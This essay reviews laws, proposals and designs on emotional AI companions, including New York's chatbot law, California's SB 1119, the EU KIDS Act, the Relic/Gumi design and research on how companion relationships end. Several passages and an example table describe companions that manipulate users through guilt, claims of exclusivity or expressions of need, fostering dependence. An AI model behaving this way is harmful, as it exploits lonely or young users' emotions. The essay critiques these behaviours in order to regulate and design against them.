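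The council also argued that clearly disclosing that a chatbot is an AI should be a defence. That would defeat much of the law's purpose, since most people already know they are talking to an AI and can become attached anyway. The council's request to give Article 47 time to work first is more reasonable, because that law had been in force for only six months and nobody had measured its effects.

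CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, wanted to limit the law to children under 13. It argued that a 16-year-old researching a school project uses the internet differently from a 7-year-old playing video games. That is true, but a 16-year-old can also fall in love with a chatbot, and the boy in Hochul's letter was 16. Separate rules for different ages could have addressed this objection while still covering teenagers. In June, CCIA also argued that vague definitions would discourage companies from offering beneficial AI to young people.

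Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, made a similar argument about tutoring tools, homework help and coding assistants, and said the vague wording raised free speech concerns. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, which is not a trade group, also found several categories broad or undefined. She said in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

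Her organisation gives the example of a chatbot that tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." This could be flattery, and the chatbot is also claiming an emotion, but it might encourage a child who has just described being bullied to tell an adult. The chatbot could instead say "Telling someone was a good idea", which is less warm and avoids claiming to feel proud, though it could still count as an opinion.

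The organisation also asks whether one unexpected reply could make an operator liable. The law's definition covers features that produce a forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction and does not require a pattern, although an operator could argue that the law bans "design features" and that a single reply is not a feature. Language models vary their replies, so no operator can guarantee that its model will never tell a child it is happy to help.

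Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, responded to the industry by citing the case of Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. He argued in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* that lawmakers owed it to New York's parents to take their children's safety seriously. That is a reason to act quickly, but not a reply to the complaint that the bill is vague. The attorney general, who can make rules for carrying out the law, could use them to clarify terms such as "session" and "flattery".

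The age check affects adults most. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, opposes checking every user's age and recommends a system that flags children instead. The requirement to delete age data reduces the privacy risk, but an adult who distrusts the check must still either take it or use a chatbot designed for a child. Flagging would spare adults that choice, but it would not protect children whom nobody had flagged.

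### California's reasonable measures

A stricter California bill, AB 1064 of 2025, would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual interactions, among other harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but promised to work on a new bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In September 2026 he signed SB 1119.

Brinsa explains that SB 1119 generally requires operators to take "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour, which Gluck says includes emotional manipulation. Operators also have to assess the risks to children and undergo independent audits. The June version, summarised by CalMatters, required operators to complete an assessment before releasing a new or substantially changed companion, starting on 1 July 2027. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, the assessment is annual and the audit reports are confidential.

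If a chatbot told one child that it had missed him, its operator could defend itself under California law by showing that it had trained the model not to say such things, tested it on thousands of conversations and corrected the faults it found. Under New York law, the same evidence would not be a defence, though it might persuade the attorney general not to sue.

California's approach suits language models better than New York's because it allows for occasional mistakes. But a company can follow a careful process and still sell a product that makes children dependent, especially when there is no accepted test for dependence. Parents also cannot read a confidential audit. New York's rules are cruder, but a parent who sees "I need you" on a child's phone can recognise a likely violation and report it on the attorney general's website.

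### The EU's proposed limits on emotional dependence

The European Commission published its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* on 17 September 2026. It becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states agree (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors (Euractiv, *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*).

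Article 14 would require providers of companions and general chatbots to avoid designs that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). A companion could still comfort a child or express affection if this was unlikely to make the child dependent. A single "I missed you" would probably be allowed, but a companion might not be allowed to say it every afternoon, promise always to be there and encourage the child to return whenever she felt misunderstood.

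Providers would also have to assess a system's risks before release and monitor it afterwards, though micro and small enterprises would be exempt from monitoring. Social networks and games could not switch on a built-in companion automatically or display it prominently to minors.

The proposal's memory rule is broader and more flexible than New York's. By default, a chatbot could not reuse any information from a minor's earlier conversations, personal or not, unless safety required it. The exception would cover the boy who mentioned self-harm and probably the child with the allergy. The words "by default" also suggest that someone could switch memory on.

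The exception conflicts with one of the Commission's reasons for limiting memory, which is that memory lets systems accumulate sensitive information about children. A chatbot can recall a dangerous remark only if the provider has kept it, and nobody knows in advance which remarks will matter. A provider that stored only clear statements about self-harm, allergies or abuse would miss gradual changes, such as a child mentioning friends less and less often.

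According to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026), the rules would apply to everyone unless the provider had established that the user was an adult, as in New York. Children under 13 could use chatbots only through tools controlled by their parents. Relying on parents in this way may be optimistic. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 970 French people aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. Only 32% of the parents felt sufficiently supported in helping their children with generative AI, and 14% of users aged 11 and 12 said they confided in it.

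The survey offers only thin evidence about dependence in minors. Of those who used AI companions, 59% felt they spent more time on them than they would like, compared with 45% for general chatbots. However, 92% of young AI users felt this way about at least one of the tools in the survey, which included voice assistants, so the answers may reflect ordinary regret about screen time. Half of regular companion users had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all respondents, but as Galissaire acknowledges, unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion.

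Providers would need much better evidence to predict which designs are likely to make children dependent. An afternoon's test could not provide it. Roeingh adds that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. A good experiment would give some children the suspect design for months and compare them with children who had a plainer one. Few ethics committees would approve that, so providers would probably have to rely on trials with adults, simulated users, and monitoring of children already using the product.

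## Proposed duties for designers of companions

Legislators have limited simulated emotion mostly for minors. Philosophers, roboticists and designers have proposed duties that would protect adults too. Many of these proposals depend on whether it is deceptive to build a machine that displays emotions it doesn't have.

### Whether displayed emotion deceives

Sparrow and Sparrow argue in *In The Hands Of Machines* (2006) that it is wrong to offer robots to older people as companions. A robot cannot care about anyone, so in their view a man who feels loved by one is almost always mistaken about what it is. The mistake matters because people want to be loved, not just to believe that they are. Sparrow and Sparrow borrow the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of a machine that gives people a convincing illusion of a better life. Most people would refuse to live in it, even though they would feel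 happier. By the same reasoning, the robot leaves the man no better off, and whoever gave it to him has manipulated him, even if they meant well.

The weakest step in Sparrow and Sparrow's argument is the claim that comfort from a robot depends on a mistake about what it is. In a footnote, they accept that people who understand a robot might still enjoy it, but they compare this to enjoying an interesting view from a window. That was easier to believe in 2006, when, by their account, no robot held a normal adult's interest for more than a few hours. Many people now talk to language-model companions for months and take real comfort from them while knowing that they are software.

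People can feel comforted by a companion while knowing that it feels nothing. Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, explain this with the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory that people respond to stories by playing make-believe. Someone watching a horror film can be frightened of a snake without believing there is one in the room. One woman compared her chatbot relationship to reading romance books that "you know" are not true. Sweeney (2021), in *A fictional dualism model of social robots*, adds that an emotional response can make a robot more useful without showing that the robot deserves rights. Rodogno, in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, also uses the comparison with fiction to reject the charge that affection for robot pets is sentimental.

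Voinea and colleagues call companions "leaky" fiction. Unlike a novel, which has chapters and an ending, a chatbot is available at any hour, in a window that looks like a conversation with a friend, and it remembers the user's life. If it writes that it missed the user yesterday, it appeals to the rule that friends should keep in touch. Roberts, a researcher quoted in the University of Exeter's *"Fictional" chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence*, points out that these characters can also comment on today's news and may be persuasive because they seem friendly.

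Knowing that something is a performance also gives little protection against dependence. Gamblers know that a slot machine is a machine, and they can still become dependent on it. Friend and Goffin (2025) similarly conclude in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* that the comparison with fiction offers some insight but does not remove the ethical concerns.

A British group took a position between these views in 2010. It wrote five rules, which Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016) republished in *Principles of Robotics*, and accepted that a robot toy may comfort people who cannot keep a pet. The fourth rule is that "the illusion of emotions and intent should not be used to exploit vulnerable users". The group's example is a manufacturer who tells attached owners that their robot has needs they must pay to meet. The group also held that owners should be able to "lift the curtain" and find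 out what a robot really is. It found this rule the hardest to word and suggested a bar code or a public register, but did not settle how the rule would work in practice.

The rule depends heavily on what counts as deception. Prescott, in *Robots are not just tools*, warns that combining the rule with Sparrow and Sparrow's view could lead someone to conclude that all robot companions are unethical. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue that a robot can deceive people without anyone intending it, and they judge the deception by the harm it does. Their approach would cover clingy replies that no company planned.

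The proposals differ considerably in practice. Sparrow and Sparrow would allow a robot that helps staff lift patients or carry trays, as long as the care home didn't cut staff hours. They would accept a companion only if a representative group of older people endorsed it after questioning experts, which they thought unlikely. The British group would allow a toy that looks sad when its owner leaves, but not one that keeps looking sad until the owner buys something. On the fiction view, a companion could even play a heartbroken lover for a user who treats it as a story. Voinea and colleagues would also let users play along, but would make the company responsible for keeping the fiction obvious.

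### Controls on memory

Proposals for memory usually let users do some combination of inspecting what a companion has stored, correcting it, deleting it, setting it to expire, and exporting a copy. If Anna looked through her companion's memory and found "worries easily", she could see that the model had inferred it and delete it.

A correction must reach every copy of a fact, which might appear in a record, a summary and a scheduled message. *Relic and Gumi* (Verì, 2026) therefore proposes a screen where users can preview what the companion would recall after a correction and check whether the software has changed or cancelled any planned message. The screen would also show the progress of a deletion request and direct unresolved disputes to a person.

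Under the British rules, a robot should keep the data it collects only for a limited time, to protect privacy. Voinea and colleagues would also limit memory to reduce emotional attachment. The privacy argument is better supported, because memory had little effect on attachment in the large trials.

Deleting memories to protect privacy can conflict with continuity. Suppose Anna's dog Biscuit dies of an illness in April, and her companion deletes health information after six months. If the company sells its data in November, the buyer won't learn about the illness. But if the software treated "has a dog called Biscuit" as an ordinary fact and his death as health information, the companion might ask Anna how he is. Expiry rules that treat each record separately can cause this kind of hurtful, outdated recall.

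Pausing a topic would stop the companion from mentioning Biscuit but keep the records, so Anna would avoid an unwelcome reminder but the records could still leak. Deleting them would protect her from a leak, but she would lose the shared history. Before deleting its records, an operator could offer her a copy and ask her which facts to keep. She would then have to look after the copy herself, and the companion could use it again only if she gave it back.

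### Warmth without need, exclusivity or guilt

Proposals on emotion try to keep affection while removing pressure. These invented replies show the difference:

| What Anna does | Warm reply | Reply with pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Says goodnight | "Sleep well. I hope Biscuit does too." | "Don't leave me alone again." |
| Returns after a week | "Welcome back. How was your trip?" | "A whole week. I thought you'd forgotten me." |
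| Says her sister doesn't understand | "That sounds hard. Could you tell her what you told me?" | "I'm the only one who understands you." |

The farewell experiments suggest that designers would lose little if their companions stopped claiming to have needs. Designers may still worry that a companion without needs would be dull. Sparrow and Sparrow noticed this problem in 2006, when some robot pets already sulked if their owners neglected them. Friends and animals are interesting partly because they make demands, yet manufacturers advertise robots as less demanding than either.

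Warmth alone can increase the risk of dependence, even if a companion never pressures its users. A ban on appeals to guilt or exclusivity deals with behaviour that makes it harder to leave, but an operator would need other measures for someone who keeps returning because the companion is always kind.

### Relic and Gumi

Verì, an independent researcher in Padua, has published a design that combines controls on memory and emotion. Its companion, Gumi, has an invented background and daily life. Software called Relic governs what Gumi can remember and say.

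Relic's "continuity markers" store words that the user has agreed to let Gumi remember. Suppose Anna tells Gumi on Monday that she is "worried sick" about Biscuit. Gumi first replies to her news, and may then ask whether to remember those words and check in on Wednesday. Relic creates a marker only if Anna agrees. The marker contains her words, an expiry date, a count of how often Gumi has recalled it, and a setting for whether Gumi may bring it up.

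On Wednesday, the software checks that the marker has not expired, that Anna has not paused the topic, that it is not her quiet time, and that Gumi has not been contacting her too much. If any check fails, Gumi sends nothing. By default, Gumi asks only once and drops the follow-up if Anna ignores the question. If she says she is "not worried sick, just tired", her new wording replaces the old. She can also tell Gumi to forget the marker, which removes it from later conversations but leaves an entry in a log.

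Asking users for permission stops the model from storing its own impressions as markers without their knowledge. But a person who has just described a crisis may not want to answer a question about data, and may find it awkward to refuse a companion that seems to care.

A different part of Relic handles dependence. If Anna seems to rely on Gumi too much, Relic records a warning that only the researcher can see. Gumi receives instructions, without the reason for them, to be less effusive, send fewer messages, and never suggest an exclusive bond or make Anna feel guilty for being away. If Anna brings up getting help elsewhere, Gumi can encourage it. The warning must never become a marker, so Gumi should not tell Anna that she is becoming dependent.

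This separation spares Anna an amateur diagnosis, but she could also be treated differently without knowing why. Even the planned inspection screen would leave out the warnings. Relic also has a separate user profile with room for 60 characteristics, including attachment anxiety and response to stress. The rule about agreed words applies to markers, so a user would be wrong to think that Gumi's software kept only those words.

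Much of the design is unfinished. Some messages can still bypass Relic's newer checks, Verì has not built the inspection screen for users, and nobody has verified that a deletion reaches every part of the system.

The evaluation so far provides little evidence about users. Verì ran 180 invented scenarios under five conditions but used prewritten replies, so this tested whether the software applies its rules, not how a language model behaves. In a smaller test, two real models produced 60 replies. Eighteen failed an automatic check of their wording, though none contained forbidden wording. Verì reports these failures by model, not by type of memory, so they do not show whether Relic did better than ordinary memory or no memory.

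Two adults, Verì and an acquaintance, also used Gumi for about a month in the summer of 2026. On average, Verì rated how natural the conversations felt at 4.25 out of 5, and the acquaintance rated it at 3. The acquaintance answered only 3 of Gumi's 14 check-in questions. Neither user asked Gumi to correct or forget anything, and the study did not deliberately test those functions. Nobody showed signs of dependence, so the study did not test the controls for it either. No ethics committee reviewed the study. Verì does not claim that the system is safe or effective, and lists seven kinds of evidence that it would need, of which it has three.

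### Planning for the end

*"Death" of a Chatbot*, by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, offers the most detailed proposals for endings. The researchers collected 307,717 posts from five Reddit communities and used a language model to find those about losing or leaving a companion. The model identified 86,551, and the paper cites this count as a sign of how common endings are.

That number is probably much too high. When the researchers read 500 random posts, they found 50 about endings. The model flagged 68 of the 500, including 27 that did not qualify, and missed 9 that did. If the sample's 10% rate is typical, the whole collection contains about 31,000 relevant posts. The error matters less for the paper's main findings, which come from about 800 posts that the researchers read closely, discarding irrelevant ones.

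They sorted people's reactions into seven patterns by how human the companion seemed to the user, whether the loss seemed final, and who seemed responsible for it. People who ended the relationship themselves tended to move on more easily than people who blamed the platform and kept trying to rescue the companion. One person who ended the relationship set rules, including no "one last message" and no replacement character. Another, whose companion had helped them realise that they were transgender, left to live more fully offline.

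These users may have moved on more easily because they were ready to leave. People whom an app persuades to leave may not move on as easily. Choosing to leave can also hurt. The paper opens with a married father who deleted an app because it was taking up too much of his time, and then felt empty and broken.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues combine their findings with research on grief and motivation to propose four design principles:

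- **Closure:** an ending should be clear, and users should be able to choose it. In one mock-up, the app suggests ending the relationship after a socially anxious user has reached out to a friend.
- **Restoration:** after the ending, the app should leave room for grief but also help the user turn to other things, for example by reviewing social skills they have practised.
- **Practice:** role play should prepare people for real situations, such as approaching a new friend at lunch. The mock-up has a "Roleplay mode" label and an exit button that stays visible.
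- **Relatedness:** the app should direct people towards others, for example by prompting them to write to a friend they haven't spoken to for a while.

The companion in the mock-ups is a cloud, chosen because clouds naturally form and disappear. In one screen, the cloud proposes the ending and tells the user that the skills they practised "leave with you, not with me".

These designs suit a companion that was always meant to be temporary. For updates and closures, the paper recommends assessing how users will interpret a change before making it, running the old and new models side by side for a time, and adding a "sunset mode" in which the companion mentions the coming change. Operators should also have grief specialists on their product teams and let users export their history in an open, readable format. Before changing Replika, for instance, Luka could have considered whether users would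 think their companion was gone, then told them what would change and whether they could get the old companion back.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues have not tested the designs with users, so it is unknown whether any of them reduces grief. A farewell from the companion could even make leaving harder, as it did for one woman in Chen and Hiniker's interviews. It would be safer to let users choose whether to have a farewell and to make sure the companion never uses it to ask them to stay.

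Exporting a readable history gives one person a keepsake but could prolong another's failed attempts to revive the companion. Operators could provide the file and explain that a copy may not restore the companion's manner. This would be more honest than promising to bring the companion back and less paternalistic than withholding the file.

Notice of a change or closure may not be enough on its own, since it made no clear difference to immediate distress in the Reddit analysis of 19 such events. An operator could also give adults an export tool, a person to contact, and guidance like the letter that Moxie's maker wrote for parents.

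### A duty of care and the objections to it

Most of these proposals would be voluntary unless legislators adopted them. Hong Wu, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues that EU law lacks a duty of care suited to companions that give emotional support. Legal Theory Blog's *Wu on the Duty of Care for Companion AI* (2026) sets out the argument, which covers the AI Act, the GDPR and the rules on medical devices, digital services and product liability. Wu argues that these laws protect individual rights or regulate products, and that this leaves three mismatches:

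- **Rights and relationships:** Anna might agree to every use of her data and still gradually stop seeing her friends.
- **Fixed and emerging vulnerability:** a law may protect children as a group but miss an adult who becomes vulnerable after a bereavement or months of heavy use.
- **Products and continuing care:** a safety check before release would not catch a companion that becomes cold after an update two years later.

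Wu's proposed duty would arise when a user is in serious need. Several parties could share it, but the operator would bear most of it. Wu would keep the existing laws and use the duty to help interpret the safety standards in those laws and governments' obligations to protect fundamental rights.

An operator would have to know that a user was in serious need, which usually means analysing private conversations. Voinea and colleagues also want companies to monitor chats for signs of distress and compulsive use. The more thoroughly an operator monitors chats, the harder it is to keep little data or delete it quickly. The operator may also depend on another company's model and be unable to stop its retirement, so the duty would have to include preparing users for it.

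Cost is a serious objection to some of the proposals. Running two models side by side is expensive, and a company that has run out of money cannot build an export tool. Regulators could require operators to prepare the tool and a closure plan while still solvent. That would add to the cost of starting a companion business, and some companies might decide not to offer companions.

The objection of paternalism is strongest against designs that push users towards other people. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that some users may prefer AI relationships, and that others have no accepting person to turn to. For someone who can discuss their sexuality or gender safely only with a companion, a suggestion to contact a friend could be useless or even dangerous. The user could at least ignore that suggestion, which would not be possible if the companion ended the relationship.

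Restrictions can also take away something valuable. The psychologist Paul Bloom, whom Nautilus interviewed for *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (2025), has argued that companions can be better company than many real people and that critics should consider what companions offer lonely people. Voinea and colleagues accept that companies cannot eliminate every risk, but say a company should withdraw a companion if it keeps causing grave harm despite serious efforts to fix it. That standard requires weighing the harm against what other users would lose.

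Sparrow and Sparrow would ask the people affected, but they insist that the choice should not be only between a robot and no care, because society could also pay for human carers, even if only for shorter visits. This is a fair challenge to a government choosing between robots and staff, but it is less helpful to a lonely person deciding tonight whether to open an app, since a human visit may not be available.
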